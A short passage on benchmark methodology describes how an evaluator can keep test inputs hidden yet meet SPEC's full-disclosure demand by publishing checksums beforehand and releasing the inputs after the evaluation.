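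Hidden tests make a result harder for others to reproduce, which conflicts with SPEC's demand for full disclosure. The evaluator can publish checksums of the hidden inputs before the search begins and release the inputs when the evaluation ends. Outsiders can then repeat the measurement and confirm that nobody changed the inputs after seeing the results, but the evaluator must prepare new ones for the next round.
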